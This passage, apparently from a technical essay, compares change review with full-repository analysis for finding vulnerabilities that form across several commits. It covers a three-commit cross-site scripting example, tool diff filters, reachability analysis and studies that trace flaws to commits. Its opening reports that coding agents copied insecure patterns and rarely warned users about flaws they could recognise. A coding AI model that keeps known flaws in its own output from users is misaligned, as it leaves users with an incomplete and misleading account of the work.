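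When asked, the agents often recognised the flaws they had written. The researchers asked agents using three of the models whether their vulnerable C/C++ results contained any bugs, and on average the agents identified the relevant vulnerability in 69.9% of cases. In separate copies of the conversations, the researchers asked why the agents had written the code that way, and in 76.5% of cases the agents said they had followed other code with a similar vulnerability. An agent's explanation of its own behaviour may be wrong, but the comparison between secure and insecure surrounding code supports this explanation. Agents rarely warned users without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 warned users about 11.8% of its vulnerable results, the highest rate of the five models, and three never gave a warning.

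These results suggest that an old flaw can keep leading agents to write new ones, and change review does not address this because it does not report the original flaw. Suppose agents write 100 pieces of code that resemble an existing insecure pattern, and 35 more of them are vulnerable than if the pattern had been secure. A change reviewer with 90% recall would miss three or four of those 35. Each one it missed could become another example for agents to copy. If developers corrected the original pattern first, most of the 35 flaws would never appear.

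That calculation uses the gap between secure and insecure surrounding code because a fix replaces an insecure example with a secure one. It assumes that developers fix all the similar code, as the researchers did in their secure versions. The experiments covered only one round of new code, so they did not measure how quickly flaws would multiply over many rounds. A project could also ask agents to check their own work before submitting it, but at the recognition rate in the study, about three in ten copied flaws would still get through.

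### Has old code already been reviewed?

A supporter of change review might reply that old code has already passed review and survived years of use. Some evidence supports this. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that vulnerable code disappears from projects sooner than other code, and that in some projects the difference grows over time. They suggest that codebases mature, so a ten-year-old line may be less likely to contain a vulnerability than a new one.

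Age is less reassuring about the vulnerabilities that remain. Their lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, so an old flaw is about as likely to be fixed in the coming year as a new one. With an average lifetime of four years, the share of flaws remaining after *t* years is e^(−*t*/4). Developers would fix about 22% of the remaining flaws each year, and about 8% of the original flaws would remain after ten years.

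Earlier reviewers were also limited by the tools and knowledge of their time. NGINX runs a large part of the web, yet a flaw in its code lasted from 2015 until 2026, when several research teams found it independently.

The objection does hold for a static analyser when its rules, the code, the settings and the libraries are all unchanged.

### Late reports and missing owners

Supporters of full-repository analysis concede that its reports arrive late, when the code is already in use and attackers may already have found the flaw. A report also needs an owner with the time and authority to act on it. Infer's nightly list at Facebook failed largely because its reports did not reach such people at a useful moment.

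Anthropic's Project Glasswing has had a similar difficulty on a larger scale. The project began in April 2026 and uses the company's Mythos model to look for vulnerabilities in widely used software. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, it reported 530 serious vulnerabilities to open-source maintainers in about a month. Maintainers had patched 75 of them, or 14%, when Anthropic published its first update, and some had asked the company to slow down. That count was early, because patches took two weeks on average and some reports may have been only days old. Anthropic says the limit is now people's capacity to check reports and write and distribute patches. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found the low number of patches strange and criticised Anthropic for not releasing more details.

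Even a project with active maintainers may have to delay other work to fix bugs. The developers of the database PostgreSQL postponed a release by three weeks, from October 29 to November 19, 2026, to make room for fixes. ITPro reported 86% more fixes than in the previous version.

Companies that sell these tools are trying to reduce the work that follows a finding. AWS (2026) says Continuum ranks vulnerabilities, proves which ones attackers can exploit, applies temporary protections and proposes lasting fixes. Katie Norton, an analyst at the research firm IDC, says in TechTarget's *AWS AI Agents hone DevSecOps chops amid GitHub troubles* that competing products are moving in the same direction. AWS sends lasting fixes through the customer's review process, so the customer still decides whether to accept them.

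Some code has no owner. Help Net Security reports that Forescout found vulnerabilities in products whose vendors no longer exist. Organisations that use those devices may have to disconnect or replace them because no one will patch them.

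## Following data flows and dormant code across commits

If change review caught each vulnerability as it formed, fewer would be reported late. Catching them is difficult when their parts arrive in separate commits, especially if one part is code that nothing uses yet.

### One vulnerability in three commits

Suppose a discussion site accepts three commits over a few weeks:

```
# Commit 1 adds a function to author.py. Nothing calls it yet.
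def show_author(page, name):
    page.write("<p>Posted by " + name + "</p>")

# Commit 2 adds a function to account.py. It runs when a user submits a form.
def save_name(request, user):
    user.display_name = request.POST["display_name"]
    user.save()

# Commit 3 adds one line to view_post, an existing function in post.py.
    show_author(page, post.author.display_name)
```

The function in commit 1 puts a name on a web page without escaping it (encoding the characters that browsers treat as code). Commit 2 lets users choose a display name and stores it in the database. Commit 3 shows that name on every post the user has written. A user can now carry out the cross-site scripting attack described earlier by choosing a name that contains a script, which will run in the browser of anyone who opens one of their posts.

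The data flow grows as follows:

```
After commit 1:  name → page.write
After commit 2:  name → page.write
                 form → display_name → database
After commit 3:  form → display_name → database → view_post → show_author → page.write
```

After commit 1, the code has a sink but no source. Commit 2 adds a source, but no path connects it to the sink. The call in commit 3 completes the path.

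An analyser can follow the whole path only if it detects that `view_post` reads the database field that `save_name` filled. Some analysers avoid the problem by treating all data from the database as untrusted. That would expose this flaw but also produce warnings about text that only the site's staff can write.

Assuming a capable reviewer, the four review designs could report the following:

| Design | Commit 1 (uncalled function) | Commit 2 (stored name) | Commit 3 (new call) |
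|---|---|---|---|
| Diff alone | A warning about the missing escaping | A warning about storing unchecked text | At most a suspicion, because the diff does not include `show_author` |
| Repository as context | The same warning, noting that nothing calls the function | The same warning, noting that no page displays the name | The whole path, attached to the new call |
| Whole codebase against a baseline | No complete path | No complete path | The whole path, attached to any line on it |
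| Whole codebase, all findings | No complete path | No complete path | The whole path, in this run and every later one until someone fixes it |

The last two rows describe a static analyser that reports only complete paths. An AI reviewer that read the whole codebase could also give the earlier warnings.

A warning on commit 1 would be the easiest way to prevent the vulnerability, since the developer could add the escaping before anyone used the function. But the warning might be wrong, because some projects expect the caller to escape text before passing it on, and escaping it twice would garble names that contain an ampersand. A team might also configure its tools to hide warnings about code that nothing calls, but it would then need those warnings to reappear when something does call the code.

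### Why there is always an activating change

Commit 3 is the activating change, the first change after which someone can trigger the vulnerability. Any flaw that is absent from the first version of a program and present in the last must have an activating change. If an attack fails on version 0 and works on a later version *n*, it must first work on some version *k*. It fails on version *k* − 1, so the change between those two versions activated the flaw. This is true however many commits contributed to the flaw and however far apart they were.

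The reviewer of the activating change does not need to remember the earlier commits, because the code they added is still in the repository. For the same reason, a tool that keeps no state across commits can detect the vulnerability if it can read unchanged code and report what it finds there. *CrossCommitVuln-Bench* (2026), a dataset of Python vulnerabilities that formed over several commits, is therefore too broad in describing them as invisible to all tools that keep no such state. An author who deliberately splits a vulnerability across commits can make every diff look harmless, but one of the changes must still activate it.

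Change review therefore has only one chance to report the complete flaw before it becomes part of the baseline. To use it, the reviewer must run on every change, read the unchanged code that the change affects, and be allowed to report a flaw whose dangerous line was added in an earlier change.

A change other than the one that adds the call can activate the flaw. If commit 2 had arrived last, the site would have displayed only staff-assigned names until that commit let users choose their own, and the flaw would have appeared then. If `show_author` had escaped names from the start, a later commit that removed the escaping might have activated the flaw. The order matters because some tools report a flaw only when the change touches a particular part of the path.

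Rodríguez-Pérez, Robles and colleagues, in *How Bugs Are Born*, developed a similar idea to trace the origins of bugs. They imagined a perfect test that could decide whether any given version had a bug, and looked for the first version that would fail it. Some of the 116 bugs they studied in two open-source projects had no commit that introduced them. In one case, code in the search software Elasticsearch downloaded add-ons from GitHub. About seven months after developers wrote it, GitHub changed its interface and the code stopped working, although nobody had edited it. The next commit was the first to fail the test, even if it only corrected a spelling. The activating-change argument covers such cases only if "change" includes events outside the repository, and those events do not trigger change review.

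The usual way of tracing a bug assumes that the lines a developer edits to fix it are the lines that introduced it. In the example, a developer would probably fix the flaw by adding escaping to `show_author`, so this method would trace the flaw to commit 1, which was harmless when it was made. In the same study, Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues tested four algorithms based on this assumption and found that the share of true positives never exceeded 63%.

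### What change scans may report

Semgrep, AWS and GitHub publish rules for what their tools read and report when they scan a change. The outcomes for commit 3 are deduced from those rules and have not been tested.

Semgrep's diff-aware scan cannot follow data between files. For commit 3, it would scan only `post.py`, which passes a name to a function defined in another file. It would not detect that the function leaves the name unescaped, so it would miss the flaw.

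The next full scan could follow the path, but only if the rule's author has enabled cross-file analysis. By default, Semgrep goes back to analysing one file at a time if preparing for cross-file analysis takes more than 5 GB of memory, or if the scan has not finished after three hours. The company says this usually happens with very large repositories. Both kinds of scan could therefore miss the flaw in a large project.

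The differential scan in AWS Security Agent comes closer to meeting the conditions. According to AWS's *Run a differential code scan with S3*, the scan uses the complete repository as context and limits its findings to the changed lines. AWS also says it can identify changes that expose existing vulnerabilities. The scan could therefore trace the name from `save_name` to `page.write` and attach a finding to the call in commit 3.

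But the scan gets its context from a copy of the source code that the customer uploads separately. If the customer last uploaded the code before commit 1, the copy contains neither `show_author` nor `save_name`, and the path has no source or sink. AWS advises customers to keep the copy up to date. Each scan reports at most 30 findings, most severe first, so the scan of a very large change could omit a less severe flaw. This type of scan runs only when a customer's software requests it, so the customer has to set up a request for every change. AWS also recommends occasional full reviews to catch problems outside individual changes.

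**CodeQL** is GitHub's own static analyser. GitHub's *Code scanning shows more accurate and relevant alerts on pull requests* (2023) explains that GitHub used to show every alert unique to the pull request's branch, even one unrelated to the proposed change. That rule would have allowed an alert on commit 3. In March 2023, GitHub began reporting only alerts inside the lines that the pull request changed, which GitHub said made them easier to fix promptly.

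The current filter compares each alert with the diff. GitHub's *Using incremental analysis with the CodeQL CLI* describes the steps:

1. List the line numbers of all added or modified lines. A part of the diff that only deletes lines adds nothing to the list.
2. Take the alert's primary location and any related locations.
3. Keep the alert if at least one of those locations overlaps a line on the list. Otherwise, remove it.

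For a data-flow alert, the primary location is normally the sink. The source is a related location, which GitHub's *Triaging code scanning alerts in pull requests* shows as a link labelled "user-provided value". According to GitHub's *SARIF support for code scanning*, the steps between them are in a separate part of the results file called `codeFlows`. The filter does not check that part. CodeQL can also save time by not computing alerts that the filter would remove. For example, the settings for one JavaScript query in GitHub's *CodeQL library for JavaScript/TypeScript* limit the search to flows with a source or sink in the changed lines.

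These rules imply different results for different activating changes:

| Activating change | Part of the path on an added or modified line | Likely result on the pull request |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces `escape(name)` with `name` in the line that writes the page | Sink | GitHub shows the alert |
| Lets users choose their names, if commit 2 arrives last | Source | The filter keeps the alert, but the pull request's check probably does not show it |
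| Adds the call to `show_author` (commit 3) | Middle step | The filter removes the alert |
| Deletes a separate line, `name = escape(name)` | None | The filter removes the alert |

Another GitHub rule applies to the second row. A pull request's check shows an alert only if the pull request added or edited every line the alert identifies. If those lines are the alert's primary location, changing the source is not enough to make the alert appear, because the sink is still an old line. Commit 3 would have the same result if CodeQL treated the database as untrusted, since the source would then be the new line that reads the name.

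In both the first and last rows, a developer makes the same mistake of removing the only protection against a malicious name. GitHub reports the flaw if the protection was part of the line that writes the page, but not if it was on its own line. The last result follows from the filter's design. When a pull request contains only deletions, GitHub tells users of its command-line tool to add a placeholder to the list of changed lines. Without it, the filter would switch off and CodeQL would report every alert in the codebase.

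CodeQL can still find these flaws after the merge, because the scan of the main branch does not use the filter. GitHub's rule delays their detection, but it produces reports that developers are more likely to act on, which is consistent with Facebook's experience with Infer.

A tool could avoid the delay by comparing its findings with a baseline and attaching each new finding to the changed line that caused it. If that line was deleted, the tool could attach the finding to the nearest remaining line.

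### Finding newly reachable code

Comparing findings reveals a flaw only if the analyser has a rule for it. For other flaws, an AI reviewer or a person has to read the relevant code. When a change puts dormant code into use, that code may not appear in the diff.

One remedy is to work out which code the change has made reachable. A call graph records which functions can call which others. *ATLANTIS* (2025), which describes an automated system for finding vulnerabilities, defines reachability analysis as using this graph to determine whether code can run from one or more entry points. An entry point is a function that something outside the program can start, such as one that handles a web form.

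Let R(version) be the set of functions in a version that can be reached from its entry points by following zero or more calls. The code to review is then:

```
newly reachable = R(new version) − R(old version)
code to review  = changed functions ∪ newly reachable
```

The minus sign removes everything that was already reachable, and ∪ combines two sets. In the example, `view_post` and `save_name` are entry points because the website runs them when someone opens a post or submits a form.

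| Version | Reachable functions | Newly reachable | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before commit 1 | `view_post` | – | – |
| After commit 1 | `view_post` | None | `show_author` |
| After commit 2 | `view_post`, `save_name` | `save_name` | `save_name` |
| After commit 3 | `view_post`, `save_name`, `show_author` | `show_author` | `view_post` |

For commit 3, the reviewer would receive both the changed function `view_post` and the newly reachable function `show_author`. The reviewer would therefore see the missing escaping when it became dangerous, even though nobody had edited `show_author` since commit 1.

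The reviewer would still have to find out where the name came from. `save_name` has been reachable since commit 2, so the formula does not select it again. If commit 2 had come last, the formula would have selected `save_name` but not `show_author`, which would already have been in use. Selecting newly reachable code therefore does not replace data-flow analysis, though it can supplement it.

Earlier research compared call graphs for a different purpose. In *Call Graph Evolution Analytics over a Version Series of an Evolving Software*, Chaturvedi (2022) looked for patterns in how the call graphs of ten large systems changed between versions, to help engineers identify calls that needed attention. The formula above needs only two versions and one subtraction, but it depends on both graphs being reasonably complete.

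### Calls that are missing from the graph

A static analyser can easily add a call to the graph when the code names the function directly, as commit 3 does. Many programs instead choose which function to call while running. For example, `post.py` might keep a table of functions for the different parts of a page and run `sections["author"](page, name)`. The name `show_author` would then appear only where the program fills the table.

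Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026), in *When Static Reachability Says No*, tested how much a call graph can miss. They built call graphs of two small Python programs with the code analyser Joern, then ran the programs and recorded which functions executed. In asciinema, which records terminal sessions, only 11 of 134 functions were reachable from the entry points in the graph, but at least 113 of the other 123 ran. In the second program, Sublist3r, 19 of the 24 functions classed as unreachable ran.

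The researchers chose programs for which Joern's graph disagreed with one that other researchers had built by hand, so these figures are not typical error rates for Python programs. The handmade graph was also unreliable. Of the 66 asciinema functions that were unreachable in both graphs, 57 ran.

A few missing calls caused much of the problem. asciinema stores the code for each command as a value and later runs whichever one the user asked for. Adding three missing calls for this mechanism and one for a function passed as a default value made 50 of the 113 functions reachable. Joern also failed to find the function in a small test program that used a table like the one in the `sections` example.

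If a call is missing from both the old and the new graph, the function it leads to will never appear as newly reachable. The missing call can also hide the effect of direct calls added later. If a developer adds a direct call inside asciinema's recording code, Joern's graph can show the new call, but the recording code already appears unreachable, so whatever it calls appears unreachable too. A tool can reduce this problem by counting every changed function as an entry point in both versions. It would then detect new direct calls from changed code, but it would still miss calls through a table.

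Upgrading the analyser can cause the opposite error. Between two releases of Joern, the number of calls in asciinema's graph fell from 406 to 310, although the program had not changed. The same functions remained unreachable, but a tool that compares two versions of a program should build both graphs with the same Joern release.

Reflection causes similar gaps. A program that uses reflection finds a class or function by a name stored as text. *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph* (Rafieian, Hicks and Wei, 2026) gives a short Java example in which a program stores the name "Target" in a variable, loads the class with that name, and calls one of its functions. The analyser OPAL misses the call because it can only resolve a name written directly into the loading instruction. In a real program, the name might come from a settings file that the analyser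 never reads.

Rafieian and colleagues built CGRizz, which looks for such gaps in three Java analysers. It compares the static call graph with the calls that occur when a program runs, and an AI agent suggests why the analyser missed each call. CGRizz accepts an explanation only if a test program reproduces the problem and two further checks support it. It then adds warnings to the analyser to show later users where their call graph may be incomplete. On programs new to the system, the warnings flagged 74% to 92% of the gaps. A coding agent also used CGRizz's reports to remove 30 of 47 problematic patterns without breaking the programs.

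Such warnings would let a change reviewer treat some code as possibly reachable rather than safe to ignore. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski tried a simpler version that changed a verdict from "not reachable" to "unknown" when the code around a function looked suspicious. It corrected 62 of the 113 wrong verdicts in asciinema, but none of the five that concerned security findings, all of which were in functions that ran.

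### Feature flags and outside settings

Developers often merge unfinished code behind a feature flag, a setting that turns part of a program on or off. Commit 3 might have read:

```
if settings.SHOW_AUTHOR:
    show_author(page, post.author.display_name)
```

An ordinary call graph includes this call whether the flag is on or off, because the analyser treats both settings as possible. `show_author` would become reachable when the project merged commit 3, perhaps months before anyone turned on the flag. This gives reviewers time to find the flaw. But if they dismiss the warning because the feature is off, they won't be warned again when an administrator turns it on, unless that also triggers an analysis.

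Google had an outage of this general kind in June 2025. According to the company's incident report, quoted by Willison (2025), Google added code on May 29 that checked customers' usage limits, and released it region by region. The part that later failed never ran during the release, because only a certain kind of policy could trigger it. On June 12, someone added such a policy to a database. According to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*, the policy contained blank fields that the new code could not handle, and the program crashed repeatedly.

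The change to the database activated the flaw, so a review triggered by commits would not have run that day. A reviewer had a better chance of catching the flaw on May 29, by noticing that the new code did not handle missing values. A full analysis of the repository between the two dates could have found the same mistake. Neither check would have required knowing about the future policy, only that a field might be blank.

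### Knight Capital

Unused code caused a much larger loss at Knight Capital, an American brokerage whose trading made up about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, its software sent millions of unintended stock orders in about 45 minutes, and the company lost more than $460 million. Knight later paid $12 million to settle charges from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2013).

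The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the failure back nine years. Knight's order-routing system split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier part of the system without retesting Power Peg. The move left the unused function unable to stop when an order was complete.

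In 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on August 1. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once turned Power Peg on. Knight installed the new code in stages starting on July 27, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked the installation.

When the programme started, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag turned on Power Peg, which kept sending orders after it had bought or sold enough shares. It turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades. Knight's staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers. This made things worse because the old code on those servers began responding to the flag too.

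The SEC's account describes Knight's controls but not how Knight reviewed code, so any claim about what each kind of analysis could have found is an inference. Reviewing the 2005 change offered the clearest opportunity to find the fault. The change moved a counter that Power Peg needed in order to stop, and a reviewer who checked Power Peg as well as the counter's new location could have seen the problem. The SEC similarly concluded that a rule requiring Knight to retest the code in 2005 could have revealed the fault.

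Full-repository analysis could have found the defect at any time in the next seven years. Power Peg was still callable, so an analyser could have reported that it might send orders without limit. This would have required a rule about order limits, or an AI reviewer that could infer what the function was for. A search for unused code could also have prompted Knight to delete Power Peg, but only if the search included the company's settings or records of what its servers ran, because in the code alone Power Peg would have looked like a feature that someone might turn on.

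For the same reason, the formula for newly reachable code would probably not have helped. An ordinary call graph would have counted Power Peg as reachable before the 2005 change, after it, and after any later change to the flag.

Reviewing the new code in 2012 might not have exposed the danger either. Knight intended to delete Power Peg, so the finished version would not have contained the faulty function. The failure happened because one server still ran the old version while the rest of the system used the flag for its new purpose. To catch it, a reviewer would have had to ask what would happen while both versions were in use, which is normal when a company installs software in stages. A new flag would probably have been safer, since the old code would not have responded to it. The SEC also concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have revealed the server that the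 technician missed.

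## How often vulnerabilities take several commits to form

A reviewer with only the diff could in principle report most vulnerabilities if most of them formed in a single change. If most took several changes, the reviewer would also need to read unchanged code. Researchers have tried to measure how common each case is by tracing known vulnerabilities back from the commits that fixed them, and their results depend heavily on the tracing method.

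### Tracing a flaw back from its fix

Public records of a vulnerability often link to the commit that fixed it, but rarely to the commits that caused it. Researchers therefore start from the lines that the fix changed. The standard method, SZZ (named after its inventors, Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller), takes the lines that the fix deleted and uses `git blame` to find the last commit that changed each one before the fix. It treats those commits as the source of the flaw.

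Some fixes delete nothing because they only add a missing check. *TraceVIC* (Tanish, Okhravi and colleagues, 2026) reports that this was true of 183 of 755 Linux kernel fixes (24.2%). Basic SZZ, which traces deleted lines, finds no origin for such flaws. Some later versions instead trace the unchanged lines around the addition, on the assumption that whoever wrote those lines should have included the check.

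Even when there is a line to trace, its last edit may have nothing to do with the flaw. Tanish and colleagues give the example of CVE-2014-2309, a kernel vulnerability that let a remote attacker use up a machine's memory by making it create unlimited routing entries. Five commits edited the same function call before the fix:

| Commit | Change to the function call | Effect on security |
|---|---|---|
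| 1 | Added an argument | None |
| 2 | Added an empty argument | None |
| 3 | Added an option that exempted new entries from a count | Created the flaw |
| 4 | Simplified the arguments | Flaw remained |
| 5 | Added another argument | Flaw remained |
| Fix | Stopped using the option for some entries | Removed the flaw |

Only commit 3 made the call unsafe. A method that chooses the latest edit would select commit 5, one that chooses the earliest would select commit 1, and one that counts every edit would find five contributing commits.

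### An average of 4.7 commits, but a median of two

In *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, Iannone, Guadagni and colleagues applied a version of this method to 3,663 vulnerabilities in 1,096 GitHub projects. They started with the 142,546 records in the US National Vulnerability Database as of November 2020, and kept those with a usable fix in a repository they could still access. They traced the lines each fix deleted. Where a fix only added a block of code, they traced up to three lines on either side of it. They ignored comments, blank lines and test files.

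The method found an average of 4.71 contributing commits per vulnerability, but the median was two, so a few extreme cases raised the average. It found more than one contributing commit for 2,232 of the vulnerabilities (60.9%). In these, the first and last contributing commits were about four years apart on average.

The flaw with the most contributing commits, 205, was an SQL injection flaw in Exponent CMS, a program for building websites. Its developers had fixed it as part of a general security overhaul that deleted about 52,000 lines. Iannone and colleagues found that, across the 205 commits, developers had kept adding database queries without proper protection. An unprotected query can be dangerous on its own, so a change reviewer could have reported many of these mistakes one at a time. The high count shows that developers repeated a mistake, not that the flaw took 205 commits to form.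 Such repetition may be the main reason SQL injection flaws had the highest average of the common types, at 18.4 commits.

Two of the researchers also checked a random sample of 376 of the method's 17,239 pairs of vulnerability and commit, and judged that the commit had contributed to the vulnerability in 68% of them. Most of the errors came from fixes that included unrelated work. If 68% holds for all the pairs, the average number of contributing commits per vulnerability falls from 4.71 to about 3.2.

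The effect on the 60.9% figure is harder to estimate. Since 39.1% of the vulnerabilities had one contributing commit and the median was two, at least 11% had exactly two. If one of those two commits was wrongly identified, the vulnerability really had only one. The researchers got similar results when they repeated their analysis using only the pairs they had confirmed. However, those pairs came from a random sample of about 2%, which will rarely include every commit for the same vulnerability, so this is weak evidence about how many commits each one took.

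The method can also undercount contributing commits. In the discussion-site example, it would probably find only commit 1, although the attack also needed the code from commits 2 and 3. The true share of vulnerabilities with several contributing commits could therefore be higher or lower than 60.9%.

### A dataset of multi-commit vulnerabilities

*CrossCommitVuln-Bench*, which the independent researcher Arunabh Majumdar published in April 2026, looks more closely at a few cases. He selected candidates from security advisories about Python packages:

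| Selection step | Number left |
|---|---|
| Advisories of high or critical severity | 1,200 |
| Fix available on GitHub | 696 |
| Fix changed at least two Python files | 80 |
| Top candidates, ranked by number of distinct commits behind the fixed lines | 30 |
| More than one commit confirmed by `git blame` | 23 |

The last step gives a rate of 77% (23 of 30), but this is not an estimate for vulnerabilities in general. Majumdar ranked the candidates by the number of commits behind the fixed lines, so the top 30 were the ones most likely to involve several. The earlier requirement that the fix change at least two files probably favoured such cases too. The overall rate could be anywhere from 3%, if none of the other 666 advisories with fixes involved several commits, to 99%, if all of them did.

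Majumdar then studied 21 candidates by hand. He read each fix, traced the vulnerable lines to the commits that had introduced them, and read the full diff of each of those commits. He rejected four candidates because the flaw had been present in the first version of the code, and two more because one of the commits looked dangerous by itself. The remaining 15 make up the dataset. They had an average of 3.1 contributing commits, and the time from first to last ranged from 21 days to almost four years, with a median of 58 days.

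The dataset records each contributing commit's role, such as adding a source, adding a sink or removing a protection. Majumdar did all the annotation himself. He later annotated three of the vulnerabilities again without looking at his first results, and his new descriptions were consistent with the first ones.

He tested two static analysers, Semgrep with its community rules and Bandit, which is designed for Python, on the 15 vulnerabilities. He first ran both on each contributing commit, then on the whole codebase just before the fix. At least one tool gave a relevant warning for 2 of the 15 vulnerabilities (13%) when run commit by commit, and for 4 (27%) when run on the whole codebase.

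Both commit-by-commit detections were poor. One was a warning about `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code, in commits whose titles described them as security fixes. Majumdar expects developers would dismiss such a warning. The other concerned a secret key written into the code, a minor part of the vulnerability. The main problem, which the tools missed, was that more than 200 of the program's endpoints (addresses that other software can call) did not check the caller's permissions. No rule covered that missing check, so the detection on the accumulated code was also incomplete. Without this vulnerability, the scores would be one for commit-by-commit scanning and three for the accumulated code.

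These results are weak evidence for full-repository analysis. The difference is only two vulnerabilities, which could easily be chance. Majumdar also excluded candidates with a commit that looked dangerous by itself, and those are the ones commit-by-commit analysis would be most likely to catch.

More importantly, both tools missed 11 of the 15 vulnerabilities even when all the code was present. In four of the 15, the program performed the dangerous operation through its own helper functions, which are hard to recognise for tools that look for the names of known dangerous functions. Three others came from a missing check, which the tools had no rules to detect. Better rules or a more capable reviewer would probably help more than waiting for all the commits.

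Majumdar has also built a tool, POSTURA, that keeps a record of possible threats from one commit to the next. It detected three of the five vulnerabilities he tested. POSTURA also follows data flows and uses different rules from Semgrep and Bandit, so this record may not be why it did better than they did.

### How reliable is tracing?

*VICBench* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested how well vulnerabilities can be traced to their origins, using 100 vulnerabilities from 88 projects written in Python, Java or C++. To establish the right answers, one of the researchers and an AI agent separately looked for the commit that introduced each flaw. They chose the same commit in 71 cases, and a second person settled the other 29. Finding the origin of a flaw is therefore difficult even for someone who examines each case individually.

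The researchers then compared the results of two automatic methods with these answers. Here, recall and precision apply to the commits that introduced flaws rather than to the flaws themselves. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

| Method | Vulnerabilities | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-SZZ, which looks for the earliest edit | 40 | 52.3% | 24.5% | 33.3% |
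| LLM4SZZ, which also uses a language model | 100 | 56.9% | 31.0% | 40.1% |

So about seven in ten of the commits that LLM4SZZ chose were wrong, and it missed over 40% of the right ones.

Moved code is one reason these methods identify the wrong commit. In 2016, a developer of the login software pac4j wrote code that accepted identity tokens without the signature that proves where they came from. The developers moved this code to a new file in 2018 and fixed it in 2021. Both methods traced the vulnerability to the 2018 commit instead of the 2016 one, because `git blame` can follow a renamed file but does not by default follow code moved from one file to another.

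These scores do not directly measure the accuracy of Iannone and colleagues' count. Lu and colleagues recorded one introducing commit for each vulnerability, though they acknowledge that other commits may have contributed to some of them. Their scoring would therefore count a correctly identified second commit as a mistake. The 68% precision in the earlier study was for the easier question of whether a commit had contributed at all.

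Newer methods do better on some projects. In *Exploring Early Vulnerability Analysis via Automatic Identification of Vulnerability-Introducing Commits* (November 2026), Qi, Wang and colleagues tested methods on vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. On 557 recent vulnerabilities, F1 ranged from 25.7% for basic SZZ to 41.2% for their own method, which scored 75.6% on the text editor Vim. Tanish and colleagues trained a model to compare all the edits in a line's history. On kernel vulnerabilities, the commit it ranked first gave an F1 of 73%, compared with 60% or less for methods based mainly on `git blame`. On four projects outside its training data, its F1 was 85%. Both methods look for the commit that introduced a flaw, so neither provides a better count of all the commits that contributed.

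### Commits and reviews are different units

Even perfect tracing can find only the steps that the project's history preserves. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (Przymus, Weiner and colleagues, 2026) compared the commits that introduced kernel vulnerabilities with those that fixed them. The introducing commits added 575 lines on average and the fixes added nine, although a few very large commits account for much of the difference.

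Przymus and colleagues examined 23 of the large commits by hand. Most added a complete feature, such as a driver for a new device, or reorganised existing code. Some were large because maintainers had combined several smaller patches into one before merging them. The researchers therefore describe such a commit as a "coarse snapshot" of a longer process, in which the flaw may have developed over several revisions. In an extreme case, many kernel vulnerabilities trace back to the April 2005 commit in which Linus Torvalds moved the kernel's code into Git without its earlier history.

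Combining patches makes it look as though fewer commits contributed to a vulnerability than actually did. A change reviewer may then see all the parts of the flaw together, so combining patches does not necessarily make the review harder. The same applies to the combined diff of a pull request with ten commits.

The number of separately reviewed changes that contributed to each flaw would be a more useful figure for change review, but neither Iannone and colleagues nor Majumdar counted them. If the commits were traced correctly, the long gaps between them in both studies suggest that many of the flaws involved more than one review.

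### Many contributing commits, one activating change

Vulnerabilities can average 4.71 contributing commits and still each become exploitable through a single change, because earlier commits can supply code that the attack needs. Researchers can test for that change directly by running the same attack on the versions before and after it. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this for most of their cases.

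Iannone and colleagues call the last contributing commit the "turning point" and date the start of the vulnerability from it. This commit is only an estimate of the change that activated the vulnerability. In the kernel example, the flaw already existed when the last edit before the fix was made, so this rule would give too late a date.

The introducing commit that Tanish and colleagues look for can also differ from the activating change, because they exclude any later commit that merely exposes an existing flaw. In the discussion site example, their definition could point to commit 1, which left out the escaping, even though the attack became possible only with commit 3.

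Which figure matters depends on the method of review:

| Method | What matters | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Change review with the diff alone | Whether the flaw's parts arrived in separately reviewed changes | If they did, no single diff contains the whole flaw |
| Change review with the repository as context | The activating change | The earlier parts are already in the repository, so this is the first chance to report the complete flaw |
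| A tool that remembers suspicious code from earlier commits | The contributing commits before activation | Each one is a chance to give an early warning |
| Full-repository analysis | Neither the number of commits nor their order | All the parts are in the current code, so what matters is how soon the next analysis runs |

If multi-commit vulnerabilities are common, that is a strong reason to let change reviewers read the rest of the repository, but a much weaker reason to add scheduled full analyses. The extra vulnerabilities that a full analysis finds are those the change reviewer failed to report when they became active, however many commits contributed to them. The 60.9% figure does not mean that full analysis would find 60.9% more vulnerabilities, or that change review must miss that share.

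### Code written by agents

The vulnerabilities in these studies were introduced by accident, and people wrote most of the code. Iannone and colleagues collected their data in 2020, before coding agents were in use. Majumdar's cases are more recent, but his dataset does not record whether a person or an AI system wrote each commit.

There appears to be no published count of how many commits contribute to each vulnerability in agent-written code. The closest source is Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, a public list of vulnerabilities that AI coding tools helped to introduce. It had identified 78 by March 24, 2026, after scanning 46,831 advisories, 24% of which had a fix. It traces each fix with `git blame`, checks the commits it finds for signs of an AI tool, and uses a language model to judge whether each AI-marked commit caused the flaw. It cannot identify AI-written commits that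 lack such signs, and it does not report how many commits each vulnerability took.

*SWE-chat* (2026) used Semgrep to measure new security warnings in commits from real programming sessions. It found 0.47 per 1,000 lines in "vibe-coded" commits, in which people leave the coding to an agent, and 0.12 in commits that people wrote alone. It compared the code before and after each commit but counted only warnings in the files the commit had modified. If a commit completed a data flow to a sink in another file, a warning at the sink would not have counted. The figures therefore don't show how many flaws formed over several commits.

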